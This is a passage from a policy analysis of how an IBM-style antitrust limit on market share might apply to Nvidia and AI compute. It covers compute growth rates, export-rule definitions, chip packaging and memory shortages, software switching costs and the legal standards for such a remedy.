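These errors are a good reason not to base a court order on outside estimates. Capacity could still be measured, because the companies know how many chips they have shipped, while Epoch AI has to work backwards from revenue, guessed prices and analysts' reports. A law could require designers and owners to report their chips by model, as Texas requires power companies to report their generating capacity. Most of the remaining disagreement would then be about definitions and foreign or hidden chips.

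### Definitions in existing law

Laws on AI often use "compute" to mean the total number of operations used to train a model, rather than capacity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second are more like the car's speed. The European Union's AI Act uses the total to identify powerful models, but it is a poor measure of how much hardware their developer controls. One H100e running at full speed for a year performs about 6 × 10²² operations, so a developer could reach 10²⁶ with 1,600 H100e in a year or 19,200 in a month.

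American export rules measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and Rubin has 140,000 at either 8 or 4 bits. Rubin again counts as 8.8 H100s. TPP shares the main weakness of H100e, which is that it leaves out memory and networking.

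In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the AI diffusion rule, the first of these rules to set percentages. It required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, with some exceptions. One exception let a foreign buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*), or about 1,700 H100s.

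Large data-centre companies could apply for a broader approval, which limited where they could put their chips. An American company had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least 75% in the United States and a group of close allies combined. It could put no more than 7% in any other single country. These were percentages of the company's own computing power, so it could check compliance without knowing what its competitors owned.

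The diffusion rule may still be legally in effect, although people often describe it as withdrawn. In May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the law firm Pillsbury wrote that the rule was still legally in effect. It was discussing a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the announcement was itself a rule the department had to submit to Congress. The conditions for approved data centres were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. The department had abandoned a planned replacement by March, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

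The rule on sales to China took effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips such as Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case review, replacing a presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence. One condition is that the total TPP of all exports of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the total TPP of that chip shipped to customers for use in the United States.

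The 50% limit is measured against the number of chips shipped to American customers. If they have received 1 million of a chip, the exporter can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau, or one-third of the combined total. The chip's TPP cancels out because both shipments are of the same chip, so the exporter only has to compare numbers of chips.

The rule also settles several questions about which chips to count. It counts chips shipped since the product first went on sale to American customers, whether or not they are installed or still in use. It counts them by where customers will use them. It identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size, connection speed and peak power, so an H100 and an H200 are different products despite having the same TPP. Epoch AI groups the two together, so its data could not show whether Nvidia had met the condition.

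To be eligible, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so the bureau evidently did not think processing speed alone was enough. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm that the chips do not exceed their declared specifications. The same check would suit a limit on market share, because a supplier would have a reason to understate its chips' performance.

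A limit on one company's share of all AI compute would need an agreed way to convert between rival chips, such as how many Google TPUs equal one Nvidia Rubin. It would also need reliable figures from the companies that made or owned the chips. Neither export rule had to compare competitors in this way, because the 2026 rule compares a chip with itself and the diffusion rule compared a company's foreign capacity with its total.

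## What rapid growth does to a limit on share

When a market more than doubles every year, a company's share of everything in use depends mainly on what it has sold recently. A firm with 65% of the world's AI compute could fall to 50% within a year without giving up any chips, by supplying only about 40% of new capacity. But if a court forced it down to 50% and it kept supplying 65% of new capacity, it would regain more than half of the lost share within a year.

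### How fast capacity is growing

Emberson's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, or a doubling about every seven months, has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It comes from a trend line through the capacity sold each quarter, so it combines the faster growth of 2023 with the slower growth since. Josh You's newer *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) separates the two periods and finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

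Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July, according to Epoch AI.

These figures describe new capacity, whereas a limit like IBM's applies to total capacity. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total grows at that rate too. After a boom, the total grows faster than sales for a while because the stock from earlier years is small compared with current sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025 while additions grew by a factor of 2.7. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in capacity over the latest year at a factor of 2.6. A factor of 2.5 a year is therefore a reasonable guess for the near future, though the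 average since 2022 is 3.3.

### From new supply to total share

Suppose total capacity grows by a factor *G* over some period. A firm starts with a share *s* of the total and supplies a share *a* of everything added. If the total starts at 1, the additions come to *G* − 1, and the firm ends with

new share = (*s* + *a*(*G* − 1)) / *G* = *s*/*G* + *a*(1 − 1/*G*)

With *G* = 3.3, the starting share counts for only 30% of the result and the share of new supply for the other 70%. Rearranging the formula gives the share of new supply that brings the firm to a limit *c*:

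*a* = *c* − (*s* − *c*) / (*G* − 1)

A firm that goes from 65% to 50% of the world's total in a year can still supply about 43% of the new units. If the world starts with 100 units and ends with 330, the firm goes from 65 to 165 by supplying 100 of the 230 new ones. It complies with the limit even though its own total grows to about two and a half times what it was. The uncertainty about growth barely changes the firm's share of new units, which stays between 41% and 45% across Emberson's interval. At the newer growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it is 40%.

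In a market growing only 10% a year, the same firm would still have 65 units out of 110, or 59%, after a year of adding nothing. Only divestiture could bring it to 50% by then. Holding back can work within the period only if the total grows by at least a factor of *s*/*c*, which is 1.3 in this case.

Growth lowers a firm's share of total capacity only if the firm supplies a smaller share of new capacity than it holds of existing capacity. Nvidia supplied between 61% and 65% of new capacity in every quarter from the start of 2024 to September 2025, by Emberson's figures. It had a larger share of the older chips, so its share of the total fell from about 78% in March 2024 to about 64%. The fall is still roughly nine points after allowing for the makers missing from the data before 2024. Now that the two shares are nearly equal, growth alone will not lower Nvidia's share of the total any further.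 For that share to fall from 65% to 50% in a year, Nvidia's share of new capacity would have to drop by more than 20 points, and it had varied by only four points in those seven quarters.

A company's share of the total can also rise towards its share of new supply. The five hyperscalers went from 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's quarterly figures imply that the total grew about eightfold in that time, so the five must have bought about 72% of what was added. If they keep buying that fraction of new supply, their share of the total will level off at about 72%.

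### Why a one-time sale fades

Suppose a court orders the firm to sell capacity until its share falls from 65% to 50%, but the firm keeps supplying 65% of all new capacity. When total capacity doubles, half of it is old, of which the firm has 50%, and half is new, of which it has 65%. Its share is then 57.5%, so it has regained half of the 15 points it lost. With the next doubling, it regains half of the rest.

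| Growth in total capacity per year | Share of new supply that takes a firm from 65% to 50% in a year | Share one year after a forced cut to 50%, still supplying 65% | Time for half the lost share to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Not possible | 51.4% | 7.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 20% | 55.0% | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 59.0% | 9 months |
| 3.3 times | 43% | 60.5% | 7 months |

The firm would have to sell 3 million H100e, which is 15 points of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and nearly a quarter of its holdings. But Nvidia alone shipped about that much in the last three months of the year. Rapid growth would also reduce the effect of selling whole data centres. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if a rival received the largest one, a year later its site would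 be less than a third the size of the largest at that time.

Only an owner can make such a sale. Nvidia's customers already own the chips that make up its 65% share, so a court could change that share only by changing what Nvidia sells next. Google owns its chips and could sell some of them. If the limit on owners were 20%, Google could get there from 25% by selling about a million H100e or, at the current growth rate, by buying no more than 17% of the world's new capacity for a year.

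### Slower growth, worn-out chips and rivals that stand still

The examples so far assume steady growth, but spending may not keep rising. Epoch AI explains the current pace as the product of growth of about 70% a year in the hyperscalers' capital spending and about 30% a year in the computing that chips deliver per dollar. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after 2026.

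If spending stopped rising but chips kept improving, additions would still grow by 30% a year. If the total had grown to 2.5 times its size the year before, it would then grow by about 78% in the first year and 57% in the second. The firm trying to get from 65% to 50% in a single year would have to limit itself to 31% of new supply if it did so in the first year, or 24% in the second. A rule that requires moderate restraint in a boom can become close to a ban on sales in a slump, when the firm can least afford to lose them.

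Retirements make little difference while growth lasts. With growth of 2.5 times a year, even if chips lasted only three years, the short end of Epoch AI's range, about 10% of the starting stock would wear out during the year, and the firm could supply about 41.5% of new chips instead of 40%. Retirements would matter more if growth stopped. With a four-year life, owners would then replace a quarter of all chips each year, so shares would keep changing. A printer could keep a press for much longer, and the 1963 order included a price rule for presses more than eight years old.

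The assumption most likely to fail is that rivals make up whatever the firm holds back. Suppose rivals have 35 of the world's 100 units of AI compute and the firm has the other 65. Without the limit, the total would grow to 250 in a year, with rivals supplying 35% of the 150 new units. If rivals cannot supply more than that, they end the year with 87.5 units, and a firm that must not exceed half the total can also have only 87.5. It could add 22.5 units instead of 97.5. The total would reach 175, so the limit would cut the growth of the world's AI compute from 150% to 75%.

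### The 1956 timetable applied to chips

A seven-year wait ending in December 2026 would have begun before Nvidia shipped its first A100, in June 2020. Three generations have followed the A100, namely Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Every chip in use when the order was issued would probably have worn out before the company's share was tested. Growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply total capacity about 600 times in seven years, which is hard to believe, but even at 1.5 times a year, the starting capacity would equal only 6% of the final total.

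The order might also name the wrong company. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. OpenAI alone, starting from 11% to 15%, would pass 50% in four to five years. Spending on compute is also growing quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The decree could safely name IBM seven years before the test date, but a rule for AI would need to apply to any company over the limit on that date.

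The amount IBM had to sell depended on total capacity at the test date, eight months before the deadline for selling presses. The same rule would require too small a sale for AI compute, because AI capacity would grow by 84% in eight months at its current rate. If a firm with 65% of capacity were 15 points over the limit on the test date, that excess would be only 8 points of the total at the deadline. A firm that still supplied 65% of new chips would therefore have 57% after the sale. To correct this, the amount to sell would have to rise with the total until the day of the sale.

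IBM's price ceiling would also work badly for AI chips. It was the price of a new press of the same model, less 10% for each year of age. H100-type chips sold for about $25,600 in 2025, down from $30,700 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Under IBM's ceiling, the owner of a two-year-old H100 could have asked up to $20,500 in 2025, when the same computing speed cost between $13,200 and $16,800 on a new GB200. The owner could have asked the full permitted price, found no buyers and kept the chip, which is roughly what the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

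The ceiling would fail because it compares the price of a used machine with that of a new one of the same model, and newer models quickly take over in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 first shipped in mid-2025 and already made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling by the end of that year. Once a model goes out of production, it has no new price. A better ceiling would start from the lowest price per H100e among new chips of any model and subtract 10% a year. For the two-year-old H100, that would give at most about $13,400. Such a ceiling would matter most in a shortage like that of early 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

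### Four ways to set the test

The next table compares four designs with a 50% limit. The firm starts with 65% of total capacity and supplies 65% of new capacity whenever the rule allows, while total capacity grows 2.5-fold each year. Under a design with a single test, the firm supplies only 40% of new capacity in the year before the test, then returns to 65%.

| Design | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 7 years | 8 years |
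|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test after seven years | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% | 59% |
| A test every year | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No more than 50% of new supply | 56% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| One test when capacity has quadrupled | 56% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 65% |

**One test date** is simple, and it suited cards because IBM could not have changed its share much in a few months. An AI firm can ignore the limit for six years and prepare for the test in the seventh. A firm already close to the limit needs little preparation. With a share of 51.6%, which IBM had in 1962, it could get under 50% by delaying one month's deliveries until the day after the test.

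**Repeated tests** prevent the rebound. A firm that kept supplying 65% would have to sell 15% of its holdings every year, so most firms would presumably prefer to supply less. Its share could still climb from 50% to 59% between annual tests, but only to about 53% between quarterly ones. Repeated tests suit owners of compute, because they can sell some of it. A chip designer like Nvidia would need to face some other consequence for failing a test, such as a smaller allowance the following year.

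**A cap on new supply** limits the one thing a designer controls, and it never requires a sale. The firm's share of the total approaches the cap without reaching it. In a slow-growing market, the approach would be very slow. With growth of 10% a year, a firm capped at half of new supply would still have about 58% of the total after seven years.

The cap also ties the firm's sales to those of its competitors. Under a 50% cap, it can sell at most one unit for each unit they sell. In the earlier example, where competitors supply 52.5 new units and cannot add more, the firm could sell only 52.5 instead of 97.5, and the world's new supply would fall by 30%.

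The firm also cannot know its rivals' sales until the period is over. A regulator could base the firm's allowance on what its rivals sold the year before, but if their sales were growing 2.5 times a year, the firm would get 29% of new supply instead of the intended half. Using the previous quarter's sales would raise its share to 44%.

Quarterly figures fluctuate, however. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100e in each of the two quarters and all other suppliers combined had shipped 1 million, the doubling alone would have cut Nvidia's share of new supply from 67% to 57%. A four-quarter average would be steadier but would still depend on accurate reports from rivals. Outside estimates would not be reliable enough, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* records one revision that raised its estimate of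 TPU capacity by 36%.

**A trigger that adjusts with growth** would apply the test after a set amount of expansion instead of on a calendar date. If the test came when capacity had quadrupled, the wait would be about 18 months at current rates and nearly three and a half years if growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year. At 10% a year it would be more than 14 years, so the rule would also need a deadline. The trigger could also determine the remedy, which would be restraint on new sales if growth is fast enough for that to work and divestiture if it is not.

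The parties would then have another number to argue about. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the amount of work the world's chips could do in running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6 times. At those rates, capacity would quadruple in 11 months by the first measure and 17 by the second. A dominant supplier could also postpone the test by shipping less, although it would lose sales.

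The last row of the table shows that good timing does not make the result of a one-time test last longer. For owners, the growth trigger could determine when the first test happens, with annual tests after that. For designers, a cap on new supply averaged over four quarters looks more workable, provided the regulator can loosen it when rivals fail to expand.

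## Whether rival suppliers could fill the gap

A firm with 65% of new supply can get down to a 50% cap if its rivals sell more or if it sells less, but in the second case buyers get fewer chips. In AI, which of these happens depends largely on factories that neither Nvidia nor its main rivals own, and in 2026 those factories cannot keep up with demand.

### What a cap does if rivals cannot grow

Suppose rivals supply *R* and the cap is *c*. The most the leading firm may supply is

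*cR* / (1 − *c*)

and the total cannot exceed *R* / (1 − *c*). With the leader at 65 units and rivals at 35, a 50% cap lets the leader supply 35. If rivals can add nothing, the total falls from 100 to 70. A 60% cap would leave 87.5, and a 40% cap about 58.

To keep the total at 100 units under a 50% cap, rivals would have to supply 50, or 43% more than they otherwise would. In a market growing 2.5-fold a year, that means increasing their output 3.6-fold in one year. A smaller increase would still help, since rivals supplying 42.5 units would bring the total to 85.

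How much prices would rise depends on how willing buyers are to buy less. The table shows the worst case, a fall from 100 units to 70, and assumes that all sellers charge the same price for the same computing speed.

| Fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price | Price | Leader's revenue | Rivals' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +104% | +10% | +104% |
| 1% | +43% | −23% | +43% |
| 2% | +20% | −36% | +20% |

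In the first row, the leader sells 46% fewer chips and earns more money, as a cartel does when its members agree to cut production. AI may be close to that row in the short run, since a company with a finished data centre is unlikely to leave it empty just because chips cost more. Memory prices also suggest this. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory could more than double in 2027, partly because long-term contracts are tying up supply.

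The rivals' revenue rises in every row even though they make no more chips, so the cap could give them less reason to expand. If buyers spend a fixed sum, as in the middle row, the rivals together collect half of it however much they produce. A small supplier such as AMD could still gain by taking sales from the other rivals. Google would have less to gain this way because it made over 60% of the computing power that Nvidia's competitors shipped in late 2025.

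The effect on Nvidia's research is harder to predict. If the cap counts H100-equivalents, a chip that is twice as fast uses twice as much of the allowance, so Nvidia could charge more for each chip but sell only half as many. It would do better to improve whatever the count leaves out, such as memory, networking and power consumption. Customers value those too, so the research would not be wasted, but the choice of measure would influence what Nvidia's engineers worked on.

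Economists have found that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because profits shrink and rivals copy new products quickly. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan 2025) applies this "inverted-U" pattern to AI. When one firm has about 60% of a market, more competition would probably still encourage innovation. But if rivals cannot fill the gap left by a cap on Nvidia, prices will rise without more competition. Customers Nvidia had to turn away would buy even a mediocre chip from someone else.

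### How fast rivals could expand

In 2025 the scarcest inputs to AI chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. TSMC could have made more AI processors by taking wafers from phone makers, but it would have lacked the capacity to package them.

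By September 2026, wafers were also scarce. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC had shortages in its two most advanced processes and in packaging, with Nvidia and Apple the dominant customers. Amazon's chip unit had still obtained more 3-nanometre capacity, so a rival can expand during a shortage.

TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Over two years, that would be growth of 41% a year, far below the 2.5-fold annual growth in AI compute. Newer chips make up part of the difference by providing more computing per wafer. Packaging companies cannot add lines quickly because the wait for equipment is eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

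Chip factories take longer still. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028 (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Earnings Call*). It also brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027. Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (Park, 2026, *TSMC Sees "No Sign" of Slowing Chip Demand*). The company has sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data-centre construction, so that it does not rely only on what customers tell it.

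Rivals could try other manufacturers. Li (2026) reported in *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel* that Google and Nvidia were considering Intel as a backup for making and packaging their chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he welcomed Intel's help with packaging.

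Wei was much less encouraging about moving production of the chips themselves to another manufacturer. He said a designer needs about five years to learn the new manufacturer's process, run test chips and wait for capacity. TSMC has an interest in telling investors that its customers cannot easily leave. But even if a designer began moving now and took half as long, it would have no chips from the new factory until 2029.

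Memory may be the hardest input to increase. The three large makers had allocated all their 2027 production of high-bandwidth memory by early August 2026, according to Bao's *Three Largest Memory Makers "Sold Out" for 2027* (2026). Buyers typically got 60% to 70% of what they wanted, often after paying a deposit. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production under long-term agreements and expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

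Electricity limits the whole market, whichever company makes the chips. If power runs out first, replacing Nvidia's chips with less efficient ones reduces total computing capacity, even if factories can make enough of them. By Epoch AI's figures, a site of fixed size that replaced a typical 2025 mix of Nvidia chips with Amazon's Trainium2 would lose about a fifth of its computing capacity.

### Capacity that Nvidia gave up

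A cap would also free some of the packaging capacity Nvidia now uses. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* reports that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, over half of TSMC's total. If Nvidia cut its supply from 65 units to 50 and its packaging in proportion, it would release about 190,000 wafers. That is more than AMD's entire demand for 2026, which Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts at about 130,000.

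AMD could probably use many of the wafers that Nvidia would give up under a cap. Digital Citizen gives an estimate of 530,000 wafers for AMD in 2027, which would raise its share of packaging demand from about 9% to 20%. Morgan Stanley also expects Nvidia's share to fall, as Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. However, much of AMD's growth comes from ordinary server processors, which companies need more of to run AI agents. A cap on AI chips would not count these processors, and wafers used to make them would not replace Nvidia's missing supply.

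Google may have a more direct use for the capacity. *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck*, an unconfirmed report, says Google cut its 2026 production target from 4 million TPUs to 3 million because it could not get enough packaging. If the million TPUs cut from the target were seventh-generation chips, they would have provided about 2.3 million H100e, roughly three-quarters of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

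The packaging lines are fairly interchangeable. DIGITIMES forecast that one version of TSMC's process, CoWoS-L, would make up 75% of the total by the end of 2026, and listed Nvidia, AMD and Meta among its users. Wei said TSMC already works with customers to balance its wafers between different kinds of processor.

The processor wafers are less interchangeable. Nvidia's Blackwell uses an older process than the 3-nanometre one used for AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU, so a cut in Blackwell production would not free wafers suitable for those AMD and Google chips. TSMC is converting some older equipment to 3 nanometres, and the mismatch will shrink as Nvidia moves to Rubin, which also uses a 3-nanometre process. Memory also has to match the chip, so a designer whose processor takes an older type of memory could not simply use stacks made for Rubin.

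How soon rivals could fill the gap would depend heavily on when a regulator announced the cap. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. A rival with a finished design could therefore turn released capacity into chips in about four months, if it also had the memory. But according to Bao's report, memory makers divide up the following year's production in July and August. Rivals would have time to bid for their share if the regulator announced the cap in the spring, but might have to wait a year if it did so in the autumn.

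Nvidia might also prefer to keep its capacity idle. Suppose it holds enough for 65 units, rivals hold enough for 35, and Nvidia faces a 50% cap. It could give rivals enough capacity for another 15 and sell 50 units at the old price, or give them none and sell 35 at a higher price. If buyers spend a fixed sum, Nvidia earns the same revenue either way, and making 35 chips costs less than making 50. It would gain from helping its rivals only if higher prices drove away enough buyers, or if it had already paid for capacity it could not otherwise use. A cap would therefore need a separate order requiring Nvidia to release manufacturing capacity.

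### Moving software away from Nvidia

Customers must also be able to use the rivals' chips. CUDA is Nvidia's set of tools for programming its processors, including compilers and large libraries of ready-made routines. Many developers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which runs on several makers' hardware, so the basic description of a model may need little change. The expensive work is adapting the routines that engineers tune for one chip's memory and arithmetic units, and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.

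The cost of moving is largely fixed, so it is a much greater burden for small customers. Suppose moving takes 100 engineers one year at $500,000 each, or $50 million. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute, that is 0.5% of the bill, and a supplier could cover it with a very small discount. A start-up that spends $20 million a year could not afford it.

Poor performance on the new chips can cost a large developer more than the engineers who convert its software. If the chips did 10% less useful work than expected for six months, the developer in this example would lose $500 million worth of computing time. Epoch AI cautions that chips with the same H100e score can also differ in how stable their software is. AI models that write code should make the conversion cheaper, but engineers still have to test the result on the new hardware.

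Nvidia's CUDA software is unlikely to prevent rivals from filling a large part of the gap, because the biggest developers buy much of the compute and are best able to switch chips. Anthropic already uses chips from three makers. A cloud company with thousands of smaller customers is less free to switch, because it has to stock the chips their programs already run on. Under a cap, those customers could have to compete for a reduced supply of Nvidia chips while larger ones switched to other suppliers.

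Data-centre owners also need a supplier that will sell to them. Google has begun selling its TPUs to other companies. Through 2025, Amazon offered its own chips only in its cloud. If that continues, a company such as Microsoft could replace Nvidia's chips with Amazon's only by renting from a competitor. While chip-packaging capacity is short, outside sales do not add to the world's supply, because each TPU that goes to Oracle is one that Google cannot install itself.

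### AI versions of the 1956 entry orders

The 1956 decree made IBM sell presses to new card makers that could not get them elsewhere. Nvidia has no packaging lines to sell, but a court could require it to release part of the packaging capacity it has booked at TSMC. A tenth of the 2026 booking would be about 82,500 wafers, nearly two-thirds of AMD's demand for the year. If rivals got as much computing from each wafer as Nvidia does, this would cut Nvidia's share from 65% to 58.5% with no loss of supply. Releasing 23% would cut it to 50%. Such an order could work without a cap and might make one unnecessary, but it would need TSMC's cooperation.

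A regulator could also place the duty on TSMC. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that chip designers and manufacturers could be required to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. But "equally" is hard to define. If TSMC filled the same fraction of every order, each customer would ask for more than it needed. Wei described that problem when he said he believed every customer's forecast, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth."

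High-bandwidth memory is the equivalent of card paper, but the 1956 wording would achieve very little here because IBM had to sell only its surplus paper, and hardly anyone has surplus memory. A useful order would require enough memory to be supplied with each packaging slot that Nvidia released, and would have memory makers exchange one type for another where a rival's design required it. Rivals could not use the extra memory without packaging, so this order depends on the one for manufacturing slots.

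Royalty-free patent licences could help rival suppliers less in AI than they did in cards, because AMD, Google and Amazon already design competing processors. Nvidia's interfaces are a bigger obstacle. They include NVLink, which connects its processors, and the commands through which programs use CUDA. A licence to both would let a rival's chip run existing CUDA programs, or work in the same rack as Nvidia's, without the risk of a lawsuit.

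Corrigan's example of AT&T supports licensing in general. A separate consent decree in 1956 made AT&T license its more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and that small and medium-sized companies did much of the new patenting. This is good evidence that licences spread technology into new industries, but weaker evidence that they would help other chip designers compete with Nvidia in its own market.

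Documentation would make an interface licence usable, as IBM's drawings did for its press patents. IBM did not have to document anything newer than the decree. With AI chips, a similar cut-off would soon leave rivals with documentation only for outdated hardware. Nvidia would need to publish changes to its interfaces with each new generation, though it could keep its circuit designs secret. Neither the licence nor the documentation depends on a cap. Together they would make it easier to leave CUDA, but they would not increase the supply of chips.

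The 1956 ban on discriminating against customers who used other firms' cards would become a ban on tying. Nvidia could not require a buyer of its processors to take its switches, cables or software, or penalise a buyer for also using AMD's chips. The ban could work without a cap, but a shortage makes it hard to police because a supplier can reward a loyal customer by delivering sooner. Sitaraman and Narechania cite reports from 2023 that Nvidia favoured some customers. A court could require Nvidia to keep a record of order and delivery dates for an inspector to check.

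The ban would also have to cover financing, such as Nvidia's credit support for OpenAI's all-Nvidia data centre in Ohio. If that support depends on using only Nvidia chips, it could shut out a rival as effectively as a tied sale, even one with plenty of chips to sell.

### Whether to intervene

Corrigan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues broadly for acting soon. He says a few large companies control the resources AI developers need, the market's structure is starting to harden, and delay would entrench those companies. He also thinks smaller firms are more likely to produce disruptive inventions, while large ones may hold back products that threaten their existing business. AT&T, for example, invented an answering machine but chose not to release it.

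Neither Corrigan nor Sitaraman and Narechania propose a limit on Nvidia's share. Corrigan's main proposals on compute concern cloud companies. They include making it easier for customers to switch provider and banning the fees some companies charge for moving data out. Sitaraman and Narechania would rather set rules before harm occurs than rely on lawsuits afterwards, and they prefer a simple prohibition to one that requires constant monitoring of a company's behaviour. A percentage cap has some of that simplicity, because a regulator would not have to prove why Nvidia delivered one customer's order late.

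The case against a cap rests mainly on the shortage. Corrigan acknowledges that some people think it is too early to intervene in such a young market, though he disagrees. The 2026 supply figures strengthen their objection for chips. AMD and Google seem to have more demand than they can meet, and limiting Nvidia would not by itself give them another packaging line. Nvidia's share was already slipping without a cap. Customers may also pay more under a remedy of this kind, since Crandall and Elzinga think United Shoe kept its prices high to let competitors in.

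Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, and SK Hynix's forecast for memory is similar. Companies are signing contracts now for much of that period, so a rival that cannot get manufacturing slots in 2027 may not get them in 2029 either. Opponents could reasonably say that a regulator should wait until there is spare capacity, but the likely length of that wait is a good argument for starting with the release of slots and memory, which redistributes supply without reducing it.

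A cap could then take account of how much capacity rivals can use. Nvidia would have to offer its excess packaging and memory to other designers at cost, early enough for them to plan production, much as IBM had to offer its surplus presses for 90 days. If they accepted, Nvidia's share would fall towards 50%. If they declined, Nvidia could use the capacity itself and exceed the cap by that amount, so the limit would not leave factories idle.

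## Who could order a limit, and how long it would take

Nvidia has little reason to release manufacturing capacity or limit its own sales unless someone forces it to. In the United States, a court can impose a limit after finding that a company broke antitrust law, or it can approve terms the company has accepted, as IBM did. A legislature can set a limit without accusing anyone, or let a regulator set one. In IBM's case, more than eleven years passed between the government's complaint and the sale of the surplus presses.

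### What the government would have to prove

A company can be large without violating the Sherman Act. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* in 1966, the government must show that a firm has monopoly power in some market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out competitors, rather than simply through a better product, good managers or luck.

Nvidia's share of new AI computing power at the end of 2025 was about 65%, or 89% excluding Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. Government lawyers would therefore argue hard for the narrower market that excludes in-house chips. Judges treat Hand's figures as a rough guide and also ask whether rivals could expand if the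 leader raised its prices. The shortages of packaging and memory would help the government here, because they make it harder for rivals to expand.

Even a government victory seldom leads to a break-up. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court threw out the order a year later. It wanted a clearer sign that Microsoft's illegal conduct had created or preserved its monopoly before a court broke up the company. Without that link, a judge should normally just forbid the conduct. This standard would be a serious obstacle to a share limit. If illegal tying accounted for five points of Nvidia's 65% share, a 50% limit would take away those five points and another ten that Nvidia had won lawfully.

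An order to release packaging capacity would meet a different objection. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forcing a company to share what it has makes judges act as central planners who set prices and quantities. The Court was discussing companies that refuse to help a rival, so its warning would carry less weight once the government had proved that a company illegally excluded rivals in some other way.

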